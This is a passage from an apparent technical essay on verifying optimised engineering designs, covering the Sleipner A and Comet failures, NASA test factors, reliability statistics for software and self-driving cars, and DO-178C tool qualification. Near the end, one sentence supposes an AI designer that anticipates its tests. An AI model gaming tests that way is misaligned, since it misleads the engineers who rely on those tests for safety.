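Simulation errors can also ruin designs that people made and understood. Sleipner A was a gas platform for the North Sea with a concrete base 110 metres high. On 23 August 1991, its builders were lowering the base into a Norwegian fjord to fit the deck when a wall failed. Water poured in faster than the pumps could remove it, and the base sank and imploded. The total loss was about $700 million.

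The wall belonged to one of 32 small triangular spaces between the main cells. In *Failure of an Offshore Platform*, Collins, Vecchio and colleagues (2000) attribute the failure to a combination of two errors. The computer analysis of the whole structure seriously underestimated the shear force (which tends to make one part of the wall slide past the next) at the ends of the wall. The strength formulas then overestimated how much shear the wall could resist.

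According to an excerpt from a report by the Norwegian research organisation SINTEF, shear stress was underestimated by 47 per cent because of an inaccurate finite element approximation, in which the program had divided the structure into elements that gave a poor solution. NAFEMS, an association for engineering simulation, gives the error as about 45 per cent. If the 47 per cent figure is right, the real shear was almost 1.9 times the calculated value (1/0.53).

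That was a failure of verification, because the program solved its equations badly. The error in the strength formulas was a failure of validation. They predicted the wall would fail under 120 metres of water, but it failed under about 65. The wall should have held safely at 70 metres, and a safety factor of 1.5 would have required it to survive 105.

Engineers chose the design without a search program, but they were under similar pressure to remove material. The base had to be light enough to float, and they specified some walls as 490 millimetres thick instead of 500. Their software checked thousands of places under hundreds of load cases and flagged the critical ones for engineers to examine by hand, but it did not flag the ends of these walls. The steel stirrups that would have strengthened the wall against shear stopped just below the place where it broke, so the engineers had saved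 steel where the simulation was wrong, as an optimiser might have done. Collins and colleagues calculated that continuing the stirrups upwards would have let the wall withstand about 20 metres more water.

Neither understanding the structure nor a formal, expensive quality assurance process prevented the mistake. That understanding did make recovery easier, though. Finding every fault in the software would have taken too long, so engineers designed the whole replacement by hand, with methods from the slide-rule era. They could not have done this for a base they didn't understand. Builders had finished most of the replacement before new computer results were available.

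### Checking the winner

After the accident, Collins and Vecchio analysed the wall with software from the University of Toronto, based on a different model of reinforced concrete. Their first run predicted failure at 62 metres, close to the actual 65. Engineers can check a search's winning design in the same way before they build it. If the second program's errors are unrelated to those of the first, the search could not have selected for them, so the second estimate is free of the optimiser's curse.

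Two programs from different companies may still share the same equations or material data. A second program would not have corrected McClelland's strength predictions, for instance, if it had used the same doubtful figures for printed metal. If engineers use the second program to choose the best of ten equally good finalists, a 2 per cent error will again make the winner look about 3.1 per cent too good. They then need another estimate or measurement that plays no part in the choice.

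Simple calculations can catch large errors even in an opaque design. Forces at the ends of Sleipner's wall had to balance the water pushing on it, so an engineer could have multiplied the pressure by the width of the wall and compared the result with the computed shear. This should have made the 45 per cent underestimate obvious. Similarly, an antenna without an amplifier can't radiate more power than it receives from its cable. *Lessons to be Learned from the Sleipner Accident* (1997) recommends better coordination between the preliminary design and the finite element analysis, which would make such comparisons routine.

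Engineers also need to test the simulator on designs near the optimum, because a simulator that has correctly predicted the performance of a hundred conventional antennas may still be wrong about one made from a bent wire. They can build the winning design and several slight variations, then check whether the simulator predicts the differences in performance between them. If the winning design performs much better than the variations in simulation but not in the laboratory, its simulated advantage is probably due to an error in the simulator.

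These measurements allow engineers to replace a guessed margin with a calculated one. Suppose they build the winners of five separate searches and find that performance falls short of the prediction by 3 per cent on average, with a standard deviation of 2 per cent. If the shortfalls follow a normal distribution, the upper 95 per cent limit for the next winner is

3 + 2.13 × 2 × √(1 + 1/5) = 7.7 per cent,

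where 2.13 comes from the t-distribution and allows for having only five measurements. The engineers should therefore ask for a simulated performance at least 7.7 percentage points above the requirement. The five articles must be winners of similar searches, because a sample of ordinary designs would leave out the overrating that the search causes. Five successes also say little about a rare bug that would affect one winner in a hundred, so the engineers still have to test the article they intend to use.

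## Choosing tests for the built article

Engineers who have built the design they selected must decide which copy to test, what to expose it to, how far to exceed the expected conditions, and whether to stop before it breaks. They can run only a few tests, so they need a reason to believe the results also hold for conditions they did not try.

### Which copy to test, and how hard

NASA's minimum factors for structures appear in NASA's *Structural Design and Test Factors of Safety for Spaceflight Hardware* (2022). They multiply the limit load, which is the largest load or combination of loads that the structure may meet in service. For metal structures, engineers can choose between two approaches:

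| | Prototype | Protoflight |
|---|---|---|
| Article tested | A separate copy that will never fly | Normally the article that will fly |
| Qualification test load | 1.4 × limit load | 1.2 × limit load |
| Load the design must take without harmful permanent bending | 1.0 × limit load | 1.25 × limit load |
| Load the design must take without breaking | 1.4 × limit load | 1.4 × limit load |

Suppose a bracket has a limit load of 1,000 newtons. Under the prototype approach, engineers load a spare bracket to 1,400 newtons. It may bend permanently above 1,000 newtons but must not break. Under the protoflight approach, they load the bracket they intend to use to 1,200 newtons. It is designed not to bend permanently below 1,250 newtons, so the test should not damage it, but they still inspect it afterwards.

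Nobody loads the protoflight bracket to 1,400 newtons, so only calculation supports its last margin. This is a greater weakness if the design came from a search, because the search may have favoured designs whose strength that same calculation overestimates. Testing a prototype avoids this problem, but the prototype may differ from the article that flies. NASA therefore requires the same drawings, materials, tooling, processes and inspection methods for both, and equally competent staff. It treats prototype testing as standard for launch vehicles and for hardware that carries people, and accepts protoflight testing for other spacecraft and scientific payloads. The normal programme in NASA Goddard's *General Environmental Verification Standard (GEVS) for GSFC Flight Programs and Projects* (2021) uses a single protoflight payload.

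Design factors rise for less predictable materials. Unpressurised glass on a robotic mission needs a factor of 3.0 if engineers test it and 5.0 if they only analyse it. A fabric strap needs 4.0 if its failure could kill someone or destroy the vehicle. Flaws can make one copy of a composite part much weaker than another, so NASA normally requires a proof test of every composite article that will fly, which applies a modest overload.

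A prototype can pass a test at 1.4 times the limit load without showing what load would break it. Loading it until it breaks shows how strong it is and where it fails. McClelland learned that his model had ranked his brackets wrongly only because he broke them. Engineers can rarely afford to break a satellite, but a spare bracket is cheap. It is probably worth breaking at least one copy of an opaque design, since the break may start in a place the engineers weren't monitoring.

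### Vibration, heat and wear

A rocket's noise shakes everything on board. NASA's *Payload Vibroacoustic Test Criteria* (2026) defines most of its test levels relative to the maximum expected flight level, and adds a minimum level meant to expose poor workmanship. NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center has its own rules, *Development of Vibroacoustic and Shock Design and Test Criteria*, which set the qualification level at a statistical estimate meant to cover 97.5 per cent of cases, with 50 per cent confidence. Acceptance tests, which check each later copy for manufacturing faults, run 6 decibels lower.

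A reduction of 6 decibels halves the acceleration. If fatigue life falls with the fifth power of stress, one minute at the qualification level uses as much life as 2⁵ = 32 minutes at the acceptance level. Engineers therefore keep severe tests short on hardware that will fly. NASA defines protoflight testing as qualification levels applied for acceptance durations. A separate qualification copy must be tested for longer, because its test must cover the fatigue from the flight and from every acceptance test a flight copy might undergo.

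NASA sets a minimum life factor of 4 for wear in service. If a part will go through 1,000 load cycles, engineers must show that it can survive 4,000.

Engineers test electronics for spacecraft in a vacuum chamber, at the hottest and coldest temperatures expected, because a test in air may miss overheating. On a laboratory bench, air carries heat away from an electronic box, but in orbit the box can lose heat only through its mountings and by radiation.

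### Why a few tests can cover many conditions

In *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems*, Parnas (1985) explained why engineers can trust tests of bridges and amplifiers more than tests of software. Continuous functions describe most traditional engineering products, so a small change in conditions causes only a small change in behaviour, and the product can contain "no hidden surprises" within its normal operating range.

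Engineers can put a number on this. Suppose an amplifier's output changes by at most L decibels for each degree of temperature, and they test it every d degrees. No temperature in the range is more than d/2 from a tested one, so the output there differs from the nearest measurement by at most

L × d/2.

If L is 0.1 and the tests are 10 degrees apart, the largest possible difference is 0.5 decibels.

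Margins work because many properties get steadily worse in one direction. A bracket that has held 1,400 newtons should also hold 900 in the same direction, so one test covers every smaller load. But engineers have to know the value of L and which direction is worse. A handful of measurements can't establish either, so they rely on physics or experience with similar products.

Resonance shows how large L can be. A lightly damped part with a natural frequency of 100 hertz may move 50 times as far when shaken at that frequency as it would under a steady force of the same size. The multiple is

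1/√((1 − r²)² + (2ζr)²),

where r is the shaking frequency divided by the natural frequency, and ζ, the damping, is 0.01. At 90 hertz it is 5.2 and at 110 hertz it is 4.7, so an engineer who tested only those two frequencies would miss the peak completely. Engineers avoid this by sweeping through the frequencies or by shaking the part at all of them at once.

Buckling gives even less warning. The aluminium rod described earlier would look nearly straight at 500 newtons and bow sideways at about 540. Real parts are less perfect than their models, so engineers multiply the calculated buckling load by a "knockdown factor". NASA warns that one widely used value for composite shells, 0.65, may be too optimistic for some designs. A larger load can also make a test easier to pass. Pressure inside a thin tank helps stop it buckling, so engineers must combine the lowest expected pressure with the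 increased values of the other loads.

Fatigue depends on a part's history as well as its present load. A part that is a few load cycles from breaking may still pass a strength test. Cracks often start at a scratch or a rivet hole, and these differ between copies, so engineers can learn little about a flawed copy by testing a sound one.

Digital logic doesn't have this smoothness. If a program stores a signed number in 8 bits, adding 1 to 126 gives 127, but adding 1 to 127 can give −128. An engineer who knows about this overflow will test 127. But if a programming mistake affects only the input 93, testing 92 and 94 won't reveal it. Parnas points out that hardware is more reliable than software because manufacturers build it from many copies of small circuits that they can test exhaustively. Software seldom has this repetition. The results of some calculations, such as averages, do change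 smoothly, but engineers have to examine the program to establish that.

### How understanding guides the choice

Each of these exceptions has a suitable test because engineers already know about it. They sweep frequencies because they understand resonance, and they repeat loads because parts have broken from fatigue before.

NASA similarly assumes that the structures its safety factors apply to suit current methods of analysis, use well-characterised materials and face well-defined loads. A project can sometimes skip the strength test of a metal structure, for instance if it is simple and its load paths are easy to determine, or if it closely resembles one that has passed. Larger safety factors alone do not justify skipping the test. An optimised bracket with an unfamiliar shape would not easily meet either condition, although a stress plot might help with the load paths.

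The European space standards organisation ECSS (2019) has a separate "model factor" for how well a mathematical model represents the real structure. An engineer could reasonably raise it for an opaque design. A higher factor gives more protection against a known load, but testing with a larger load in the same direction will not reveal a weakness to heat or to a sideways load. NASA (2026) advises against using uncertainty factors in place of safety factors.

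An engineer can still look for unknown failure modes in an opaque design. Strain gauges in many places may show high stress where the simulator predicts little. Writing down the prediction before the test makes it harder to explain away a difference afterwards. Testing combinations of conditions, such as vibration while hot, may expose a fault that separate tests miss. But people choose where the gauges go and which conditions to combine, so this search is still limited by what they think of.

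### The Comet

The de Havilland Comet became the first jet airliner in scheduled passenger service in May 1952. Its cabin held a pressure difference about 50 per cent greater than was usual at the time. According to the Ministry of Transport and Civil Aviation's *Report of the Court of Inquiry into the Accidents to Comet G-ALYP* (1955), de Havilland did not try to calculate the exact stress at the corners of the windows and considered thorough testing a sounder basis for the design.

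British rules required a cabin to withstand 1⅓ P without permanent deformation and allowed the material to reach its ultimate strength at 2P. De Havilland designed the cabin for 2½ P and tested sections of it to 2P. The company and the Air Registration Board, which advised on airworthiness, believed that a cabin undamaged at 2P would not fail from fatigue at P.

When experts began to doubt this, de Havilland repeatedly pressurised a 26-foot front section of cabin that it had already used for the strength tests. By September 1953 the section had survived 18,000 cycles at about P, and it then cracked at a window corner. The company expected an aircraft to make only about 10,000 pressurised flights in its life.

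On 10 January 1954, the Comet G-ALYP broke up near Elba, killing all 35 people on board. It had passed a pressure test at 1⅓ P two months earlier. A committee reviewing the possible causes thought fire was the most likely. De Havilland's engineers still believed that the 18,000 cycles had removed any doubt about the cabin. The Board's chairman wrote that modifications would cover "every possibility that imagination has suggested as a likely cause". Flights resumed on 23 March, and G-ALYY crashed near Naples 16 days later.

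The Royal Aircraft Establishment, a government research centre, then put a complete Comet in a water tank and simulated flights by pumping water in and out of the cabin. Air would have been dangerous, because a bursting cabin would have exploded like a 500-pound bomb. These were the results:

| Article | Earlier loading | Pressure cycles at failure |
|---|---|---|
| De Havilland's test section | About 30 loadings above P, two of them to 2P | 18,000 |
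| G-ALYU, in the tank | Never above 1⅓ P | 3,060, including 1,230 real flights |
| G-ALYP | In airline service | 1,290 |
| G-ALYY | In airline service | 900 |

The court concluded that fatigue had burst G-ALYP's cabin. Investigators recovered very little of G-ALYY, but thought that the same explanation seemed to apply.

The overloads had probably strengthened the test section. Investigators estimated from measurements on G-ALYU that the stress at the edge of a window corner was about 296 megapascals at pressure P. At 2P, the stress would have been 593 megapascals if the metal had stayed elastic. That is more than the metal's strength of about 450 megapascals, so the metal at the corner must have stretched permanently.

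A simplified calculation shows why this helped. Suppose the metal starts to stretch permanently at 400 megapascals, and holds that stress while the pressure rises to 2P. When the pressure drops to zero, the stress falls by the full 593, to −193, so the surrounding metal squeezes the corner. Each later flight at P adds 296, so the stress swings between −193 and 103, compared with 0 and 296 in a cabin that was never overloaded. Fatigue cracks grow mainly while the metal is in tension, so the overloaded cabin lasts longer. With these figures, a test at 1⅓ P would reach only 395, too little to stretch the metal permanently, so aircraft in service would get no such benefit.

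The section was also unrepresentative because it lacked some of the windows, and a stiff bulkhead closed its open end near the windows that mattered. The Ministry of Transport and Civil Aviation does not determine how much each difference contributed. Ordinary variation probably can't explain the whole gap. The lives of nominally identical structures under high stress vary by a factor of at least 9, but 18,000 cycles is 20 times what G-ALYY survived.

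A larger margin would not have made the test's life estimate safe, because the choice of specimen mattered more. Dividing the test's 18,000 cycles by four, NASA's present life factor for spacecraft, gives 4,500 flights, five times as many as G-ALYY made. Dividing G-ALYU's 3,060 cycles by the same factor gives 765 flights, fewer than either lost aircraft had flown.

De Havilland's chief structural engineer knew that an overload might lengthen the section's life, but thought that 18,000 cycles left an ample safety margin. The court found this reasonable given what people knew then. For future designs, it recommended measuring stresses widely with strain gauges, and expected engineers to need two complete cabins, one for strength tests and one for fatigue tests.

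### Questions for a reviewer

Someone reviewing the tests of an opaque design can ask:

| Question | Test that answers it | Sign that the test was not representative |
|---|---|---|
| Is it strong enough? | Load a complete prototype to 1.4 times the limit load | Stiff fixtures carry part of the load, or parts are missing |
| Where does it fail first? | Load a copy until it breaks, with strain gauges in many places | It breaks where the test rig grips it |
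| Will vibration break it? | Shake it across all the launch frequencies | Its natural frequencies change when engineers mount it on the spacecraft |
| Will it buckle? | Compress a full-size copy without increasing any load that steadies it | The copy is straighter or rounder than production parts |
| Will it last? | Repeat the service loads on a fresh, complete copy for at least four lifetimes | Someone has overloaded the copy before, or the test omits a source of stress |
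| Will it work in orbit? | Run it in a vacuum at its hottest and coldest temperatures, and at several between | Air cools it, or it is switched off during part of the test |
| Will other copies work? | Test copies from several batches in different surroundings | Results change when someone swaps a component or unplugs nearby equipment |
| Does its digital logic work? | Prove the logic correct, or try every input of each small circuit | Engineers tried a few inputs and assumed that the rest would behave similarly |

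## Calculating how much reliability failure-free tests show

When a design, such as digital logic, may fail on inputs that nobody can predict, engineers have to run it many times under conditions like those in service and count the failures. If it never fails, they can use a short formula to calculate which failure rates to rule out.

### Three divided by the failure rate

Suppose a design fails at random, at a constant average rate of λ failures per hour. The chance that it runs for t hours without failing is

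exp(−λt).

This is also the chance that a design with failure rate λ passes a test of t hours by luck. A worse design has a smaller chance. Setting the chance to 5 per cent gives

t = ln 20/λ ≈ 3/λ.

After 3/λ hours without a failure, engineers can say with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below λ. For 99 per cent confidence, they need 4.6/λ hours. If the design fails once during the test, they need 4.7/λ hours in total for 95 per cent confidence.

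"Confidence" here means that the test would reject at least 95 in 100 designs with a failure rate of λ or higher. The probability that a particular design has a failure rate below λ also depends on what the engineers knew about it before the test.

Some designs act only when something calls on them, like the shutdown system of a nuclear reactor. If such a system fails with probability p on each demand, its chance of n successes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The number of successes needed for 95 per cent confidence is

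n = ln 0.05/ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p.

For a failure probability of 1 in 1,000, this comes to 2,995 demands.

Civil aviation requires a failure rate below 10⁻⁹ per hour for some safety-critical equipment. The table compares that claim with two weaker ones, at 95 per cent confidence:

| Claimed failures per hour | Failure-free hours needed | Time on 1 unit | Time on 100 units | Time on 10,000 units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
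| Below 10⁻³ | 3,000 | 4 months | 30 hours | 18 minutes |
| Below 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 | 34 years | 4 months | 30 hours |
| Below 10⁻⁹ | 3 billion | 342,000 years | 3,400 years | 34 years |

Engineers can divide the test hours among many units only if the failure rate is constant. Running 10,000 units for 18 minutes each would not reveal that a part wears out after a year. The formula therefore suits software and digital logic better than structures like the Comet's cabin, which came closer to failure with every flight.

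### Why life-critical software is out of reach

Butler and Finelli (1993), of NASA's Langley Research Center, asked in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* whether any kind of testing could support reliability claims like those made in aviation. Software either handles a given input correctly or doesn't, but it can still be given a failure rate because the inputs, and therefore the failures, arrive unpredictably.

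They began with the simplest approach, running copies of the system until one fails. They assumed a maximum failure probability of 10⁻⁹ per ten-hour flight, which is ten times stricter than 10⁻⁹ per hour. A system that just met this requirement would run for an average of 10¹⁰ hours, or 1.14 million years, before failing. With 10,000 copies, the first failure would still take 114 years on average, and projects can rarely afford more than ten copies.

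Programmers usually fix a fault when a test reveals it. Instead of counting failure-free tests again from zero, engineers can use a reliability-growth model, which fits a curve to the falling failure rate, to predict the rate after the last fix. Butler and Finelli tried this on six programs from an earlier experiment. In one program, the chance of failure per input was 0.98 after the first fix and 0.0008 after the sixth. The chance fell by a factor of about four with each fix on the fitted curve.

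A flight computer that handles ten inputs a second receives 360,000 in ten hours. To meet the requirement, its chance of failure per input must be below

10⁻⁹/360,000 = 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁵.

The curve reaches this level after 23 fixes. But testers would have to find the 23rd fault before fixing it, and it would appear only once in about 10¹⁴ inputs. At ten inputs a second, that would take 340,000 years. Finding the last fault in the other programs would take 45,000 to 680,000 years, even if the curve remained accurate so far beyond the data.

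Littlewood (2000), in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, explains that debugging has diminishing returns because faults that cause frequent failures tend to be found first. Later faults take longer to find, and fixing them improves the program less. In data from large IBM systems, about a third of the faults would each cause a failure only about once in 5,000 years of running. Because a fix can also introduce a new fault, Littlewood recommends treating a repaired safety-critical program as a new one and counting only the failure-free time since the last repair.

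### Why several versions may fail together

Another approach is to have separate teams write three versions of a program and let the computer use the majority's answer. Suppose each version fails on one run in a million, which engineers could establish in about five weeks at one run per second. If the failures are independent, the chance that at least two versions fail on the same run is about

3 × (10⁻⁶)² = 3 × 10⁻¹².

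That is roughly 10⁻⁸ per hour, which nobody could demonstrate by testing the combined system directly.

The calculation is valid only if failures are independent. In the best-known experiment, Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs, and the versions failed together much more often than independence would predict. One reason is that programmers tend to make similar mistakes. Another is that some inputs are harder than others, which makes versions more likely to fail together even when their mistakes are unrelated. Suppose 1 per cent of inputs are hard, and each version fails only on its own random tenth of those. Each version then fails on 0.1 per cent of all inputs, so independence predicts that two given versions will fail together on one input in a million. They actually fail together on 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1 of inputs, or one in 10,000.

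A project can't easily check whether its own program versions fail independently. Suppose each version fails once in 100,000 hours. If failures were independent, a given pair would fail together about once in 10¹⁰ hours. If the true figure were once in 10 million hours, engineers could test for a century and still have a 92 per cent chance of seeing no joint failure. Showing that joint failures are rarer than 10⁻⁹ per hour would take as much testing as showing the same rate for a single program. The same problem affects designs from separate runs of one search, because they share a score and a simulator, and errors in either may affect them all.

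Butler and Finelli conclude that engineers must either accept weaker requirements or give up measuring such reliability by experiment. Their argument concerns what people can show before a system enters service, and the system may still be as reliable as its makers hope. Littlewood notes that the safety records of recent civil aircraft bore out the claims made for them beforehand.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, put the limit in terms of the future. If every failure rate seemed equally plausible before the test, then after t₀ hours without failure the chance of surviving another t hours is

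t₀/(t₀ + t).

A system that has run for 1,000 hours therefore has only an even chance of running for another 1,000.

### Self-driving cars

The mathematics is the same for cars, though the required reliability is lower. Road crashes in the United States killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles in 2013. Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated in *Driving to Safety* that self-driving cars would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that their death rate is no higher. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years. Kalra (2016) pointed out in *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* that 10,000 cars would need six weeks.

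That is the minimum, because it assumes that nobody dies. If the cars' true fatality rate were 20 per cent lower than that of human drivers, they would need to drive about 11 billion miles to have an 80 per cent chance of demonstrating an improvement at 95 per cent confidence. That would take the fleet of 100 five centuries. Less serious events are easier to study because they are more common. Human drivers had 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, so 3.9 million miles without an injury would be enough to show that the cars match that rate.

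Waymo says its cars had driven over 270 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, in five American metropolitan areas. Compared with human drivers, they were involved in 95 per cent fewer crashes causing serious injury or worse. This is strong evidence about serious crashes, but weaker evidence about deaths alone. At the 2013 national rate for human drivers, about three people would have died over that distance, too few for a precise comparison. Quartz (2026) reports that the cars drive only on urban roads mapped in advance, so the results may not hold for country roads. The cars also drove most of these miles in service, whereas Kalra and Paddock asked what developers could show before release.

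### Weaker claims and faster tests

Many uses can tolerate a failure rate far higher than 10⁻⁹. The software that shuts down the Sizewell B nuclear power station in England was originally supposed to fail on no more than 1 in 10,000 demands. Littlewood recounts that experts thought the evidence supported only 1 in 1,000, and that this proved enough once engineers had re-examined the safety of the whole plant. A simpler, hard-wired system backs up the software. Showing a failure rate of no more than 1 in 1,000 with 99 per cent confidence takes about 4,600 failure-free demands, and showing 1 in 10,000 takes about 46,000. Both tests are feasible.

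Outside safeguards can stop a failure from causing an accident, and engineers can repair faults after failures in service. Bishop's *Does Software have to be Ultra Reliable in Safety Critical Systems?* uses both facts to put an upper limit on the total number of accidents rather than on the hourly failure rate. For example, suppose a program has five faults, engineers successfully fix each one the first time it causes a failure, and one failure in ten leads to an accident. The expected number of accidents is then at most 0.5, however long the program runs. This limit is less reassuring for an opaque design if repairing it means running a new search, which may introduce new faults.

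Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that engineers can sometimes measure quite high reliability. An automated system at Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory ran 320 tests a second on each processor core. At that speed, one core can run 4.6 million tests in four hours, which is enough, if none fails, to support a claim of one failure in a million demands at 99 per cent confidence. Some programs are small enough to test on every possible input. One that takes three 8-bit numbers and three yes-or-no settings has 2²⁷, or about 134 million, possible inputs, which 32 cores could try in under four hours.

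Ashmore also explains why a rough figure is better than none. Suppose a plant is protected by software and a mechanical backup that fails 1 time in 100, while a separate part fails 1 time in 100,000. If engineers assume the software almost never fails, they will focus on improving the separate part. But if they can justify only a figure of 1 failure in 100 for the software, then the software and its backup may fail together 1 time in 10,000, assuming they fail independently, so they deserve attention first.

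A shutdown program that starts afresh on each demand can handle years' worth of demands in an hour of testing. Such speeds do not make the aviation claim practical to test, because a flight-control program runs continuously and its response may depend on what happened earlier in the flight. Ashmore accepts that supporting a claim of 10⁻⁶ per hour for such software could take 4.6 million hours of testing, which is hardly plausible.

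When tests are easy to run, other doubts matter more. Another program usually checks each answer, and it may be wrong. If there is a 1 per cent chance that it overlooks an important kind of failure, running more tests with it will not remove that doubt. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) make this point in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, a review of their earlier paper. They still think the earlier paper's basic message is valid, but say they never meant to set one numerical limit for all systems.

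### Counting what engineers knew before the tests

The 3/λ formula does not account for what engineers knew before testing. A contributor to *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a mailing-list discussion, objects to Kalra and Paddock's reasoning on these grounds. The contributor argues that anyone developing a car would take precautions that give some confidence in its safety, so the useful question is by how much driving increases that confidence. Engineers can calculate this with Bayes' theorem.

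Suppose the design and analysis of a shutdown system make engineers 90 per cent sure that it has no faults. If it does have one, they expect it to fail once in 1,000 demands. The system then handles 3,000 demands without failing. A faulty system would do this with probability 0.999³⁰⁰⁰ = 0.050, so the probability that the system is faulty falls from 10 per cent to

(0.1 × 0.050)/(0.9 + 0.1 × 0.050) = 0.55 per cent.

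A faulty system has a 63 per cent chance of failing at least once in the next 1,000 demands. The overall chance of a failure in that period is therefore 0.63 × 0.55 per cent, or about 0.35 per cent.

The weak point is the guess that a faulty system fails once in 1,000 demands. Conservative Bayesian inference avoids it. Engineers state only the beliefs they can defend, here the 90 per cent, and assume the worst about everything else. If a faulty system fails with probability y on each demand, the chance of a failure in the next 1,000 is

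0.1 × (1 − y)³⁰⁰⁰ × [1 − (1 − y)¹⁰⁰⁰] / [0.9 + 0.1 × (1 − y)³⁰⁰⁰].

The chance of failure in the next 1,000 demands is highest, at 1.1 per cent, when y is about 1 in 3,300. If y were much higher, the system would probably have failed the test, and if it were much lower, the system would probably survive the next 1,000 demands as well. The worst-case figure of 1.1 per cent is three times the figure from the guess. If the engineers were only 50 per cent sure that the system had no faults, the worst case would be 7.7 per cent.

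*Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) solves a general version of this problem and shows how much an unsupported assumption can reduce the number of tests needed. Suppose engineers want to be about 99 per cent sure that a system will handle its next 46 demands. If they assume before testing that every failure probability is equally likely, they need 4,602 failure-free demands. If they keep only the probabilities that this assumption gives to three broad ranges of failure probability, they need 46,861 in one example.

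In the shutdown example, much of the confidence comes from the initial 90 per cent, so engineers need good evidence for that figure. Littlewood and Strigini argue that careful development supports a belief that software has no faults, rather than a belief that it has a particular failure rate. A proof that a circuit matches its specification could support a similar belief about a machine-made design. A high score in simulation is poor evidence for that belief, because the search chose the design for its score.

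### What every such number assumes

All these calculations depend on several assumptions:

- The tests are a random sample from the operational profile, which is the distribution of conditions and inputs the design will meet in service.
- The outcome of one test doesn't affect the next, and the chance of failure stays constant.
- Nobody changes the design after the tests.
- Someone notices every failure.
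- Nobody chose the design because it passed these particular tests.

*Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (Ladkin and Littlewood, 2015) gives an example of operating records that may not match the operational profile of a new application. A particular combination of inputs switches the software into a maintenance mode, in which it stops doing its critical job. The combination never appears in the records, but the new application may occasionally produce it. Such a mismatch can greatly weaken a reliability claim. Suppose 3,000 failure-free tests support a failure probability of 1 in 1,000, but 1 per cent of the demands in service are of a kind that the tests left out. If the design fails on all of those, its failure probability could be 11 times the claim.

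Ladkin and Littlewood insist that the two distributions must be identical. But they overstate this when they say that exactly the same inputs must recur, because random samples from the same distribution will normally differ.

The assumption that tests are independent is also easy to violate. If a program keeps information in memory, 3,000 demands might be 30 batches of 100, with all the demands in a batch succeeding or failing together. The engineers would then have only 30 independent results, enough for a claim of 1 failure in 10. Salako and Muhammad cite work showing that even small departures from independence can matter a great deal.

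An opaque design makes it harder to reproduce the operational profile, because engineers may not know which conditions affect the design. This can happen even with ordinary software. In one case that Ladkin and Littlewood describe, developers assured assessors that their program did not depend on GPS signals, but it soon stopped working properly when the assessors switched on a GPS jammer. Layzell's evolved oscillators had even less obvious dependencies. Some stopped when someone unplugged a soldering iron, and no number of tests with the iron plugged in would have revealed that.

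Engineers can keep an opaque design unchanged as easily as any other. But if they rerun the search after a small change in the requirement, they may get a completely different design, and the old tests will then give little evidence of the new design's reliability. Failures may also be harder to notice when nobody knows what the design should be doing internally, although engineers can still check its outputs against the requirement.

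Of the assumptions behind the calculation, optimisation most directly threatens the one that nobody chose the design because it passed the tests. Suppose a search produces 1,000 candidates, each of which fails on 1 demand in 500, and engineers test every candidate 3,000 times. Each has only a 0.25 per cent chance of passing every test, but two or three will probably do so by luck. Anyone who looks only at the results for one of these will claim a failure probability below 1 in 1,000, when the true figure is 1 in 500.

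The remedy is to freeze the design and then test it on 3,000 new demands that were not used in the search. This may not be enough if the designer is an AI system that can anticipate the tests. Engineers must also count their failed attempts. If they may return to the search and test up to ten selected designs, each test must be long enough to give a bad design only a 0.5 per cent chance of passing. That takes 5.3/p demands instead of 3/p, or about 5,300 for a claimed failure rate of 1 in 1,000 demands.

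## Qualifying the design tool: the rules in aviation

Nobody can test flight software for long enough to show a failure rate below 10⁻⁹ per hour, so aviation authorities rely largely on evidence about how people developed and checked the software. DO-178C, the main standard for flight software, lists what this evidence must cover. The American standards body RTCA issued it in 2011. In Europe, EASA's *AMC 20-115D* (2017) accepts DO-178C as one way, but not the only way, to meet the airworthiness rules.

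Much of the work goes into checking source code, and engineers have to repeat part of it whenever the code changes. Ansys' *Efficient Development of Safe Avionics Software with DO-178C Objectives Using SCADE Suite* (2023), a handbook from a company that sells tools for this work, says verification can take up to 80 per cent of the development budget for high-integrity software. When a program generates the code, engineers may save much of this effort by examining that program thoroughly once instead of checking all the code it produces.

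### When a tool needs qualification

Through tool qualification, an authority allows engineers to rely on a tool's output without checking it in full. Under DO-178C, a team must qualify a tool if it eliminates, reduces or automates an activity that the standard requires and nobody verifies its output. AdaCore's *The DO-178C/ED-12C Standards Suite* explains that work on the tool itself then replaces systematic verification of its outputs. A text editor needs no qualification, because it doesn't replace any required activity.

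How much evidence the team needs depends partly on the software's level, which reflects the worst effect a failure could have. A failure of level A software could be catastrophic, while the effects would be hazardous at level B, major at level C and minor at level D. It also depends on which of three criteria the tool meets:

- **Criterion 1:** The tool's output becomes part of the aircraft's software, so the tool could insert an error.
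- **Criterion 2:** The tool performs a check and could miss an error, and the team uses its results to justify dropping or reducing some other check or development work.
- **Criterion 3:** The tool could miss an error, but it replaces only the check that it performs.

Together, the level and the criterion determine a tool qualification level (TQL), from TQL-1, the most demanding, to TQL-5:

| What the tool could do | Level A software | Level B software | Level C software | Level D software |
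|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insert an error (criterion 1) | TQL-1 | TQL-2 | TQL-3 | TQL-4 |
| Miss an error, with other work dropped (criterion 2) | TQL-4 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
| Only miss an error (criterion 3) | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

These are EASA's values. The Ansys handbook gives TQL-3 for criterion 1 at level D, but this is probably a misprint, since EASA and the testing company Rapita Systems both give TQL-4.

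A tool that can insert errors needs much more evidence than one that only checks for them, because a checking tool's failure does harm only if the code already contains an error. Suppose programmers leave an error in 1 module in 100, and a checking tool misses 1 error in 100. Then only 1 module in 10,000 still contains an error after checking. If a code generator puts an error in 1 module in 100 and nobody checks its output, all of those errors remain.

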